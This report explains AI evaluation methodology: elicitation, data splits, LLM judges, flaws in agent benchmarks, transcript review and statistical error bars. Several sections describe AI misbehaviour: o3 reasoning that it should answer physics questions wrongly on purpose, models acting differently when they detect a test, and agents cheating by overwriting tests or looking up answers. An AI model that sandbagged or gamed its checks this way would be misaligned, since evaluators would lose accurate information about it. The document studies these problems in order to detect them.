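A run starts with a protocol, the full set of choices about items, prompts, settings, trials and scoring. According to the Network, a protocol should allow comparisons between models, resemble real use as far as practical, and keep costs under control. These aims often conflict. A customer-service test with long, messy conversations is more realistic than one with single questions, but it costs more and is harder to repeat exactly. The Network also considers preregistration best practice. In its version, the evaluators agree on the experiments and draft the report before they get access to the model.

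The next step is a pilot on a few items to check whether the model receives the whole prompt, the software saves the logs, and the scores are roughly where they should be. Experts disagree about how strictly to require pilots and data splits, but a pilot takes very little time and computation compared with a full run that turns out to be useless.

A pilot may also reveal that the model is not running properly. Several companies may offer the same model, and their versions can differ in ability because a provider may store the model's numbers at lower precision to save memory (quantisation), accept only shorter inputs, or format conversations incorrectly. The Network warns that average scores may not reveal such faults. It suggests checking that results on an exploratory set of only two to five items are broadly consistent with the developer's published scores. Over five items, a model that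 should score 80% gets four right on average and one that has deteriorated to 60% gets three, a difference that chance alone will often produce. The check would work much better on 100 or more of the items set aside for tuning.

Evaluators should also record the provider and the model version, since a rerun may give different answers. This can happen even at temperature zero, a setting meant to make a model always choose its most probable next word. One reason is that providers process requests in batches, which slightly changes the calculations.

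### Elicitation and the three-way split

A model often scores well below its ability on the first attempt. Elicitation means adjusting prompts, tools and settings so that the model shows that ability. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists techniques such as asking the model to break a task into parts, giving it a command line, generating several answers and choosing the best, and having several copies of the model criticise each other. It cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as increasing training compute five- to twentyfold would. Someone who tests a model with a single plain question would therefore badly underestimate the risk that it could help with a cyberattack.

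Deciding which failures to fix is difficult. METR calls a failure "spurious" if it is easy to fix and unrelated to ability, such as when a bug cuts off the end of the instructions. Evaluators may correct these even in the final run, by rerunning the task or counting it as a success. A "real" failure, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept, has no obvious fix. Evaluators should try to overcome it during development but must leave it alone if it appears in the final run. "Tradeoffs" fall between the two, because a fix for one task may harm others. An agent that checks every step may run out of budget, but telling it to hurry would cause mistakes elsewhere. METR lets evaluators either correct these throughout or try to reduce them in development and then accept what remains.

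METR described these guidelines as informed guesses and had not yet used them in a full evaluation. They were meant for estimating what a model might do after further improvement, so a buyer who wants to know how a product works today shouldn't count a failed run as a success.

Tuning creates a new form of leakage, because evaluators who try many prompts on the same items will partly select for luck. Suppose ten prompts are equally good and each would score 70% in the long run. On 200 items, the best of the ten will score about 75% on average if their errors are independent. In practice the prompts will tend to fail on the same items, which makes the effect smaller, but it doesn't disappear. The Network calls tuning on the items used for the final score one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends dividing the items into three separate sets:

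- an exploratory set of about 2 to 5 items, for reading answers by hand
- a tuning set of about 70–80% of the items, for comparing prompts and settings
- an evaluation set of about 20–30%, for the final score only

An evaluator with a 200-item benchmark could use 4 items for exploration, 146 for tuning and 50 for the final test. The exploratory answers might show that the model adds an explanation after its answer, which causes scoring errors. The evaluator then adds a format instruction, compares eight prompts on the tuning items and keeps the best. The evaluator runs that prompt on the test items, whose answers nobody has looked at. If the model gets 35 right, the reported score is 70%, even if it scored 76% during tuning.

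This split protects the score from overfitting but makes it imprecise. The margin of error on 35 out of 50 is about 13 percentage points, compared with about 6 if all 200 items counted. The proportions resemble those used to train a model, where most of the data goes towards fitting a very large number of parameters, but choosing among eight prompts needs far less data. A split of 4, 60 and 136 would still expose a prompt that causes refusals or formatting errors, and would reduce the final margin of error to about 8 points.

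The Network says in a footnote that its percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute size of the exploratory and tuning sets usually matters more. On a benchmark of 10,000 items, using 7,000 for tuning would waste money, since a few hundred would be enough. On a benchmark of 40 long tasks, reserving 20–30% for the final score would leave only 8 to 12 tasks, so it would be better to tune on a similar benchmark and keep all 40 for the score. An evaluator who runs a fixed prompt and changes nothing doesn't need a tuning set. Questions that refer to the same passage should all go into the same set, for the same reason that the hiring data needed splitting by person.

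A much higher score in development than in the final run suggests overfitting, especially if the model also fails in different ways. In that case, METR recommends testing a less heavily tuned version to see whether the tuning worsened the final result. It also suggests trying the whole procedure on a "password-locked" model, which hides an ability unless the prompt contains a password. If evaluators can't bring out an ability they know is there, they have little reason to trust the procedure on a model whose abilities are unknown.

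### Identical settings or the best settings for each model

Comparing two models seems to call for treating them identically, but a prompt that suits one may not suit the other. Suppose an evaluator gets these results:

| | Shared prompt | Prompt tuned for that model |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 80% |
| Model B | 74% | 76% |

Model B scores higher with the shared prompt, but model A scores higher with tuned prompts. An employer whose staff will type ordinary questions should probably choose B. An employer with engineers who can spend a week on prompts should choose A, as should anyone estimating the most a skilled user could get from either model.

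The Network recommends using the same rubrics and graders for every model, but letting the purpose of the test determine how far to standardise prompts and settings. This seems right, but it leaves room for unfairness, because a company could tune its own model for three weeks and a competitor's for an afternoon. It would be fairer to give each model the same amount of tuning, for instance by allowing the same number of prompts on the same tuning items, and let the resulting prompts differ. Reporting scores with both standardised and tuned prompts would be better still, and takes little extra work once the tuning is done.

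Limits on computing raise the same problem. Evaluators usually cap how many tokens (pieces of words) an agent can generate, and the same cap affects an agent that works briefly differently from one that reasons at length. According to UK AISI, raising the caps changes agents' measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks they can solve and how fast the frontier appears to advance. An evaluator could test at two or three caps and see whether the ranking changes. If it does, which agent is better depends on how much the user is willing to spend.

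### Refusals and models that recognise a test

A model that scores zero on a hacking task may lack the ability, or its safeguards may have made it refuse. The risks are very different, because someone who stole the model might be able to remove the safeguards with a little retraining. For this reason, METR treats ethical refusals as spurious failures when measuring ability. For a company deploying the model with its safeguards on, however, a refusal of legitimate work is a real failure. Evaluators should count refusals separately and record whether safeguards were active.

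Refusals can be hard to count. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that drifted into other activities or declared a task unsolvable without refusing outright. A search for words like "sorry" misses such cases.

Models may also behave differently when something in the input suggests a test. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 model reasoned that it would be penalised for doing too well on physics questions, and so should deliberately answer wrongly. Such answers would make a capable model look weak. A model could also follow safety rules more carefully during a test than afterwards, which would make an unsafe model look safe.

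Some of the cues are easy to remove once someone notices them. In AgentHarm, a benchmark that measures whether agents carry out harmful requests, error messages displayed a folder path containing the word "benchmark". Dubois and colleagues, who report that researchers discovered this only later, suggest scanning logs for words such as "test" and "scenario", and comparing how often models mention evaluation in tests and in real use.

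Evaluators can't reliably detect when a model recognises a test without mentioning it, and the Network describes measuring this as an open research problem. It asks evaluators to report any awareness they do observe and discuss how it might have affected the results. This limitation is serious for propensity tests, because it makes good behaviour during a test weaker evidence of good behaviour in use. It matters less for most capability tests, since a model can't succeed at a hard task merely by recognising it as a test.

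### Scoring with a language model

Software can easily check a number or a multiple-choice answer. Evaluators increasingly grade work such as a letter to a customer or a research summary with an LLM judge, a language model that scores answers against a written rubric. LLM judges are cheap and fast, but they make errors. They can give higher scores to longer answers and to answers from models similar to themselves, and when they compare two answers, the order can affect the result. Dubois and colleagues also describe judges that began doing the task they were supposed to grade, or reported content that clearly wasn't there.

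They recommend defining every grade in the rubric, with examples of what does and does not qualify. The judge should explain its decision before giving a grade and cite the passage it relies on, which makes mistakes easier to spot. They acknowledge that much of this advice comes from informal experience, and they list basic open questions, such as whether yes-or-no scoring works better than a scale.

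The most important safeguard is to compare the judge with people on a representative sample. Suppose a judge passes 70% of 1,000 answers. Human graders, who can't see its decisions, mark a random 100 of them. On those 100, the judge passes 72 and the humans pass 66, so the judge's pass rate is about 6 points too high. Subtracting this from 70% gives a corrected estimate of 64%. The Network mentions prediction-powered inference, which in its simplest form is this correction plus a margin of error that reflects the small human sample.

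Raw agreement can mislead when the category being judged is rare. If 2% of answers are harmful, a judge that passes everything agrees with the humans 98% of the time and finds none of the harmful ones. The evaluator should report recall and precision, and include extra examples of the rare category when checking the judge. For subjective qualities like tone, several people should grade each answer. If they often disagree, the rubric may need work before anyone can expect a judge to follow it. The evaluator should repeat the validation whenever the judge model changes.

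### Flaws in benchmarks for agents

An agent is a system in which a model uses tools repeatedly to complete a task, such as fixing a program or changing a flight booking. The evaluator has to provide an environment and a way to check what the agent did, and either can be faulty. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) studied 17 widely used benchmarks and wrote a checklist covering task validity, outcome validity and reporting.

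Task validity means that an agent can complete a task if, and only if, it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. The checklist covers whether the prompt specifies the correct tool versions, whether the software clears data left by the previous task, and whether the agent is kept from accessing the answers. It recommends freezing the environment when the benchmark is released and writing an automatic solver to prove that the tasks can be solved. Benchmark makers should also investigate odd results, such as agents failing easy tasks, which may be impossible, or succeeding only on hard ones, which may have a shortcut.

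Outcome validity means a task is scored as a success if and only if the agent completed it. The checks depend on the type of output. For text, the scoring has to accept different wordings of the right answer but reject a reply that lists every possible answer. For code, someone has to confirm that the tests are correct and cover unusual cases. When the agent changes a database, the scoring should check for unwanted changes as well as the intended one.

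Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in reporting. They also ran experiments to measure the effects of flaws they had newly discovered:

| Benchmark | Flaw | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (airline customer service) | Doing nothing counts as success on impossible requests | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |
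| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | Agents can overwrite the tests | An agent can score 100% without solving anything |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | Tests vary the numbers but not their shape or layout in memory | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena (using websites) | Loose text matching and an unvalidated LLM judge | 1.4–5.2% too high |
| OSWorld, Chrome section (using a computer) | Websites changed after release, breaking 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low |

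The figures for τ-bench and SWE-Lancer show what an agent could score by exploiting the flaw, whereas those for KernelBench and OSWorld come from systems that were attempting the tasks. So the 100% for SWE-Lancer does not mean published scores were wrong by that much. It is still alarming that an agent that does nothing beat a GPT-4o agent's 35% on τ-bench's airline tasks.

The checklist also helped improve CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known security flaws in web applications. Its scoring searched the database log for a particular command without checking that the command had run, which inflated scores by 32.5 points. Trial runs also exposed a shortcut to one of the attack targets, and closing it reduced success rates by 10%. This shows that the checklist can find serious faults when experts apply it, but not how well other teams would do with it, since some of the checklist's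 creators had built similar benchmarks.

### Agents that exploit flaws in tests

Researchers at CAISI, the American centre that wrote NIST AI 800-2, searched their old logs to find out how often agents exploit such flaws. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluator implemented it. Agents sometimes found information that revealed the solution, usually on the internet, and sometimes satisfied the automated scoring without doing the task as intended.

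Cheating produced successful solutions in 0.3% of logs for Cybench, a set of security challenges, and 4.8% for CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, the two kinds of cheating accounted for 0.1% and 0.2%. These are shares of all attempts, so if an agent appeared to solve 20% of the tasks, 4.8 points would be almost a quarter of its successes. All of these figures are lower bounds, because the search will have missed some cases.

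CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that the centre decided to run programming tests fully offline but to let agents in security tests install software and visit a list of approved sites. It kept some internet access, although a complete ban would have been simpler, because agents had been using the internet for legitimate purposes such as reading documentation, as human experts would. The centre also rewrote its instructions, some of which had failed to prohibit looking up answers while others had prohibited reasonable research. An agent that breaks an unstated rule may only have interpreted the task differently, in which case its score depends partly on how it handles ambiguity. CAISI now recommends that evaluators state every rule they intend to enforce and no others, and check for violations after the test.

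Scores can also be impossible to compare when evaluators run the same test under different rules. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access, and learned from transcripts posted by other evaluators that they ran it without. The benchmark's documentation did not specify a preferred configuration.

### Reliability over repeated runs

A sound benchmark still gives an incomplete picture if each agent attempts each task only once. The researchers behind Princeton University's comment on AI 800-2 have since extended their study to 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrowed four dimensions of reliability from fields like aviation and nuclear power, and devised twelve measures for them:

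- Consistency: whether repeated runs give the same result, by similar steps and at similar cost.
- Robustness: whether performance holds up when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions.
- Predictability: whether the agent's stated confidence matches how often it succeeds.
- Safety: how often the agent breaks its constraints and how much harm results.

One way to measure consistency of outcome is to run each task five times, take the success rate p, calculate (2p − 1)², and average the results over all tasks. A task's result is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. Suppose two agents each succeed in 60% of runs on ten tasks. One solves six tasks every time and the other four never, so its consistency is 1. The other solves every task in three runs out of five, so its consistency is 0.04. An agent that fails at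 everything would also score 1, so the measure means little unless accuracy is reported with it.

To measure robustness, the researchers divided accuracy under changed conditions by normal accuracy. They made tools fail with a probability of 20% and had GPT-4o reword each task in five ways. To measure predictability, they asked agents afterwards how confident they were. The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. It leaves out safety because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1% could still have a good average.

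The evaluation used two benchmarks: GAIA, which has 165 research-type tasks, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that an earlier study had verified. Over 24 months of model releases, reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Agents handled technical faults well, but many did worse after a harmless change of wording. Their confidence came to match their overall success rate more closely, but on GAIA it did not get better at distinguishing the tasks they had completed correctly from those they had not. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The newest models broke far fewer safety constraints, and the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

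The researchers used few benchmarks, ran each with only one scaffold (the program that gives a model its tools and instructions), and relied on an LLM to judge safety. They acknowledge that their choice of measures and their decision to weight them equally are matters of opinion. For example, taking similar steps every time is useful for an agent that processes refunds but may be a disadvantage in creative work. The finding about inconsistent outcomes is more secure, since it requires only repeating the same task and counting the outcomes.

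In their comment, Princeton University researchers ask NIST to make reliability a design principle for every protocol and repeated runs a basic requirement. The draft instead treats the number of trials as a setting that trades cost against uncertainty. Requiring repeated runs for every benchmark would be excessive, because five runs cost about five times as much as one, but it is reasonable for an agent that will act without supervision. Rabanser and colleagues themselves say that the reliability an agent needs should depend on its autonomy, because one that succeeds 90% of the time may be a good assistant to someone who checks its work but unacceptable on its own.

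They also want benchmarks that change, with renamed fields and reordered data, while Zhu and colleagues want frozen environments. A benchmark could meet both demands by generating its variations from a fixed, numbered version of a program, so that another evaluator could reproduce them exactly.

### Reading the transcripts

Researchers found many of these problems by reading transcripts, the step-by-step records of what an agent received, did and produced. Kirgis and colleagues argue that analyzing these records is necessary for any credible evaluation of agents. A pass or fail result alone can't show whether an agent fixed a bug or copied the fix from elsewhere, or whether a failed agent made a typing error or deleted a company's files.

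The guide by Dubois and colleagues, whose contributors include staff of UK AISI and CAISI, divides the work into seven steps: define the purpose, organise the logs, explore them, refine the question, build a scanner (an automated detector), validate it, and use the results. They illustrate the steps with a run of Cybench in which agents made ten attempts at each of 40 security challenges and did worse than expected.

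The researchers first read a sample of the low-scoring attempts and saw that some agents had declined to take important steps. They searched for typical refusal phrases and found a few cases, but this missed refusals that were worded differently. So they built a scanner with an LLM judge that sorted attempts by whether they contained no refusal or a partial, indirect or critical one. It analysed whole transcripts, because an agent may refuse at first and do the task later. For other questions, the guide recommends splitting long transcripts, since judges tend to overlook things in the middle.

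On 400 hand-labelled samples, the scanner chose the correct label out of four 99% of the time. The text names GPT-5 as the scanner's model but attributes this result to Claude Sonnet 4, so it is unclear which model achieved it. The researchers also used errors from this validation set to rewrite the definition of indirect refusal, then tested the new version on the same set. That breaks the held-out rule, though with so few errors the effect was probably small. Kirgis and colleagues recommend validating on labels that were not used to write the rubric.

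CAISI searched for cheating in a similar way. According to its *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), three models reviewed each transcript and rated from 1 to 10 their confidence that it contained a known type of cheating. The published rates count cases with an average of 5 or more. The reviews were much more reliable when the models also received the intended solution. Without it, they often misclassified ordinary solutions as shortcuts. During development, CAISI deliberately made the models flag too many transcripts, because people can dismiss a false alarm but can't examine a case that the models didn't flag.

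The accuracy a scanner needs depends on the question. If an evaluator wants to know whether an agent ever deletes a database, a few confirmed cases are enough, and the main concern is missing some. If the evaluator wants to estimate how much a behaviour affects the score, false positives and missed cases both matter. Kirgis and colleagues recommend first checking whether the behaviour is more common in successful or failed attempts, because shortcuts that appear almost entirely in failed attempts can't have inflated the score much.

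Their own analysis covered 13 models on the 50 airline tasks of τ-bench and found errors in 25 of the tasks. Nine contradicted the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had faults in the database or grading. Without these tasks, the average share of tasks that agents got right in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Both figures amount to about 10 tasks, so the flawed tasks had contributed almost nothing except failures. The researchers were looking for capable agents that had been marked down, which explains why they found errors in this direction. Zhu and colleagues had found the opposite problem in the same benchmark, where an agent could pass by doing nothing. Because the errors run in both directions, no single correction to the average would fix both.

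The transcripts also contained information that the scores left out. In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, a simulated customer pressed the agent to break company policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored similarly on the benchmark, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. That difference would matter to an airline choosing between them, since real customers will also ask for refunds they are not entitled to.

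Better benchmarks would reduce the need for log analysis but not eliminate it, because designers can't foresee every shortcut and more capable agents will find new ones. A harder objection to answer is that log analysis relies on LLM judges, which need checking themselves. Kirgis and colleagues reply that noticing a particular behaviour in a transcript is much easier than completing the task, so a model that would fail as an agent can still be a useful reviewer. This is plausible for visible actions such as a wrong refund, but less convincing for hidden motives, which may not show up in the transcript at all.

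Cost is also an obstacle, as a single run can use millions of tokens and involve several agents. New software such as *Transect* (2026) separates the activity of sub-agents and combines simple structural checks with optional LLM judges. An evaluator with a small budget can still learn a lot by reading runs by hand. Dubois and colleagues suggest reading both passes and failures, including successes that took suspiciously few steps, attempts that ran out of tokens, and cases where an agent solved a hard task but failed an easy one.

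## Stating how uncertain a result is

A model that scores 80% on a benchmark would probably have scored slightly differently on another run or with different items. Evaluators can estimate how large such differences are likely to be and report the estimate with the score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), by Miller of Anthropic, sets out the main methods for language models. It treats an evaluation as an experiment and takes its formulas from ordinary statistics and the social sciences. In February 2026, NIST published a report that covers some of the same material and adds a more elaborate statistical model.

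Suppose the employer in the hiring example tests a language model on 200 items. For each item, the model has to judge whether a CV meets the requirements of a job advertisement. It gets 160 right, or 80%.

### Two questions that one score can answer

The employer may want to know how well the model does on these 200 items, or how well it would do on the much larger set of CVs and advertisements they represent. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. The best estimate of both is 80%, but their margins of error differ.

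Suppose the model always gets 144 of the 200 items right, always gets 24 wrong, and gets the other 32 right half the time. If the employer reruns the same test, only those 32 items can change the score, so the standard error (roughly the typical distance between a measured score and the true value) is 1.4 percentage points. If the employer draws 200 new items instead, the score also depends on how many of them are hard, and the standard error is 2.8 points.

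The second figure comes from the usual formula for a proportion p measured on n independent items:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.8 × 0.2/200) = 0.028

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. Here that is 5.5 points, so the interval runs from 74.5% to 85.5%. About 95% of intervals calculated this way will contain the true accuracy. An employer that requires at least 75% accuracy can't be entirely sure that this model qualifies.

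NIST points out that the same formula gives too wide an interval when applied to benchmark accuracy. The right margin for these exact items is 2.8 points instead of 5.5. Two models can therefore differ significantly on a benchmark even when there is no good evidence that they differ on other, similar questions.

Most evaluators care about the wider set of questions that a test's items represent. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives two exceptions: a driving test whose questions are all published, and a set of important open problems that someone wants solved for their own sake. In other cases, the uncertainty calculation has to include the choice of items. Wang criticises Terminal-Bench, an agent benchmark with fewer than 100 tasks, for confidence intervals that reflect only the variation between runs.

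The formula for the wider set assumes that the items are a random sample from it. The review by Bean and colleagues showed that this is rarely true. If the employer took all 200 advertisements from its sales department, the interval would apply to sales jobs at best.

### Repeated trials

Running each item several times reduces one part of the uncertainty but not the other. With K trials per item, the standard error for generalized accuracy is

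SE = √((B + W/K)/n)

B, the between-item variance, measures how much the chance of success differs between items. W, the within-item variance, measures how much the result changes between attempts at the same item. Each of the 32 uncertain items has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and the others have none, so W, the average over all items, is 0.04. B is 0.12, and the two add up to the 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 in the earlier formula. For benchmark accuracy, the evaluator leaves out B because the items are fixed.

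| Trials per item | Standard error for these 200 items | Standard error for the wider set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 points | 2.8 points |
| 5 | 0.6 points | 2.5 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2.4 points |

Five trials on each of 200 items produce 1,000 answers, but the five answers to one item are not independent. Putting n = 1,000 into the formula for a proportion would therefore give a standard error of 1.3 points, about half the correct figure. That figure would be correct for 1,000 different items answered once each.

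Repeating each question helps more when the model's answers vary more between trials. Miller recommends adding trials until the variance between trials on the same question, divided by the number of trials, is much smaller than the variance between questions. Further trials then achieve little. In Miller's example, where the chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, a second trial cuts the variance of the overall score by a third and six trials cut it by five-ninths, but no number of trials can cut it by more than two-thirds. If the model answers a multiple-choice question without reasoning first, the evaluator can use the probability it assigns to the right answer as the score, which eliminates the variance between trials without repetition.

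Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero just to reduce noise, although doing so also seems to eliminate W. Each of the 32 uncertain items would become either always right or always wrong, so the variance would move from W into B, where repetition can't reduce it. The average score might change too.

### Items that come in groups

Suppose the employer had used only 40 advertisements, with five CVs for each. A model that misreads an advertisement will probably go wrong on several of its CVs, so the 200 answers contain less information than 200 unrelated ones. With groups of equal size m and a correlation ρ between answers in the same group, the variance grows by a factor of

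1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3

The standard error rises from 2.8 to 4.9 points (2.8 × √3), and the 95% interval widens to plus or minus 9.6 points (70.4% to 89.6%). The test is about as informative as one with 67 independent items.

Real groups are seldom equal, and the correlation isn't known in advance. Miller's more general formula estimates the effect from the scores themselves:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

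Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on two different items in the same group, s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers every such pair, counted in both orders. If the items in a group tend to be right or wrong together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

Miller applied this correction to results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error tripled from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which contains the same 250 maths questions in several languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62. It hardly changed on RACE-H, another reading test, so evaluators have to calculate the correction for each benchmark.

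### Comparing two models on the same items

A second model, B, gets 168 of the 200 items right, or 84%, against 80% for the first model, A. Assume again that each item has its own advertisement. If the employer knows only the two totals, it has to combine their standard errors as if the models had taken separate tests:

SE(unpaired) = √(SE_A² + SE_B²) = √(2.8² + 2.6²) = 3.8 points

But both models took the same test, and the employer can look at the answers item by item:

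| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 152 | 8 |
| **A wrong** | 16 | 24 |

The models mostly succeed and fail on the same items, with a correlation of 0.6. An unlucky draw of hard items would lower both scores, so it would have less effect on the difference between them. The paired formula takes this into account:

SE(paired) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × 0.6 × SE_A × SE_B) = 2.4 points

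The 95% interval for the difference, 4 plus or minus 4.8 points, includes zero, so model B's lead could be due to chance. The models' results differed on only 24 items, and B won 16 of them. A fair coin tossed 24 times gives a split at least that uneven about 15% of the time. If the two models cost the same, B is still the better bet, but this result would not justify paying much more for it.

The same reasoning applies to the employer's earlier comparison, in which the hiring tool found 60 of 80 strong applicants and a second recruiter found 56. Even if the tool found everyone the recruiter found, plus four more, a four-to-zero split happens by chance one time in eight.

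Miller gives a fictional example in which one model wins on two of three benchmarks, but only the other model's win is statistically significant once Miller pairs the results and corrects for groups. A reader who saw only the scores might conclude that the first model is better overall. Miller recommends that technical reports comparing models publish the paired differences, their standard errors and the correlations. Readers usually can't calculate these from the two scores, because the calculation requires each model's result on every item.

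Pairing works especially well when combined with repeated trials. Wang measured the noise in comparisons of more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, for typical pairs, variation between trials was larger than variation from the choice of items. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark with 164 problems, two models that each score about 50% have to differ by 11 points to pass the usual significance test. Either pairing or averaging over repeated trials lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

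Wang's rule of thumb for people who have only the published scores is that the paired standard error of a difference is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. In the worked example, this gives 2.8 points, reasonably close to the correct 2.4. The rule comes from tests with answers scored as right or wrong and may not hold for other kinds of test.

### How many items a comparison needs

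Power is the probability that a test will detect a difference that really exists. Evaluators usually aim for 80%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference. The number of items required is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V/δ²

V is the variance of the difference on a single item, which is 0.118 here, and δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. Detecting a difference of 4 points, or 0.04, requires about 580 items. An unpaired comparison would require more than 1,400. With its 200 items, the employer has at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 7 points or more.

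Repeated trials can make up for a shortage of items. If model B is as erratic as model A, running each item five times reduces V to 0.054, and about 270 items are enough. The employer would then pay for more than 1,300 answers per model instead of 580. This is worthwhile when answers are cheap and experts have to write the items, but not when each attempt by an agent is expensive.

Evaluators should do this calculation before the run, using a difference that would change their decision rather than one already seen in the results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends power analysis when choosing a benchmark, but doesn't explain how to do it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2020 analysis of GLUE, a set of language tests, in which Dallas Card and colleagues found that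 many of the test sets were too small to detect the improvements researchers were reporting.

### Small tests

These formulas rely on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results approximately follow a bell curve. The approximation gets worse with fewer items. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests in which they knew the true accuracy. With 100 items, the standard 95% interval contained the true value 92.5% of the time. The shortfall was larger on smaller tests, and bootstrapping (resampling the data to see how much the average moves) didn't solve the problem.

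The formula fails when a model gets everything right. For 20 correct answers out of 20, it gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval, an alternative from 1927 available in standard software, runs from 84% to 100%. In a safety test, a model that produces no harmful answers in 20 attempts could therefore still produce them 16% of the time.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian interval, which starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely and updates on the results. They argue that evaluators should use these methods for tests of any size, because the methods work at least as well on large samples. This is sensible, although it makes little difference for 160 correct answers out of 200, where the Wilson interval runs from 73.9% to 85.0%. The choice matters more for small tests with grouped items, where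 Miller's correction also gave intervals that were too narrow and only a Bayesian model that included the groups worked well at every size.

### The mixed model in NIST AI 800-3

Keller and colleagues recommend considering a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM), which is common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. A GLMM estimates each AI model's ability and each item's difficulty, then uses them to calculate the chance of a right answer. It is "mixed" because it combines fixed and random effects. Fixed effects, such as an AI model's ability, are of interest in themselves, while random effects, such as an item's difficulty, are treated as draws from a larger population. "Generalized" means that it can handle outcomes such as right or wrong, as well as measurements on a continuous scale.

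In symbols, a simple version is

logit(pₘᵢ) = θₘ − dᵢ, where dᵢ ~ Normal(0, σ²)

Here pₘᵢ is the probability that model m gets item i right, θₘ is the model's ability and dᵢ is the item's difficulty. The logit of p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which maps probabilities between 0 and 1 to a scale with no upper or lower limit. Difficulties follow a bell curve with variance σ².

Suppose a model has an ability of 2.2 and σ is 2. It has a 90% chance of getting an item of average difficulty (d = 0) right. That chance drops to 55% on an item one standard deviation harder (d = 2) and rises to nearly 99% on an item one standard deviation easier (d = −2). Averaging over the whole bell curve of difficulties, including those that no item in the benchmark has, gives a generalized accuracy of about 80%.

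NIST tested the approach on simulated data and on results from 22 language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (exam questions in many languages). NIST reports that the estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to those from simple averages, but in many cases the confidence intervals were narrower. On GPQA-Diamond, the intervals were widest with the simple average, narrower with averaging over repeated trials, and narrowest with the GLMM.

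The model also shows that GPQA-Diamond's chemistry questions were harder for the 22 language models than its physics and biology questions. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the language models. Either different questions are hard for people and language models, or the labels are unreliable.

Separating between-item from within-item variance can reveal differences that averages hide. A group of models scored about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables and one on whether arguments are logically valid. The models were more consistent across attempts at the same table question, but their success varied more from one table question to another. An evaluator could look for the table questions that models repeatedly fail, while for the logic questions it would be more useful to find out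 why their answers change.

### When the statistical model is wrong

NIST limits its claim about precision to GLMMs that are "well specified", meaning that their assumptions fit the data. The assumption that item difficulties follow a bell curve, for instance, may fail if a benchmark contains many trivial items and a few nearly impossible ones. *Misspecifying the Shape of a Random Effects Distribution* (McCulloch and Neuhaus, 2012) found that the usual method of fitting such models is robust to this violation in many common situations.

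Leaving out part of the data's structure is more serious. If the employer's 200 items come in 40 groups, one per advertisement, and the GLMM has a term for each item but none for each advertisement, it will treat the items as independent and give an interval that is too narrow. The simple version above also assumes that an item is equally difficult for every model. If one model is unusually good at long CVs and bad at short ones, a single ability score will misrepresent it.

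A dispute about mathematical reasoning shows how much these choices can matter. The GSM-Symbolic paper took 100 questions from the arithmetic benchmark GSM8K and wrote 50 variants of each with different names and numbers. It tested 25 models, found that scores fell on the variants, and concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning ability. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) repeated the test on 20 of the models, using a generalized linear mixed model with a random effect for each original question because a question and its variants are not independent. The change in scores was statistically significant for only eight models.

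They also found that the variants contained larger numbers than the originals. When they added a term for number size, it accounted for half of the cases that had remained significant. The first GLMM had omitted this term, so the effect it estimated for rewording was partly due to harder arithmetic.

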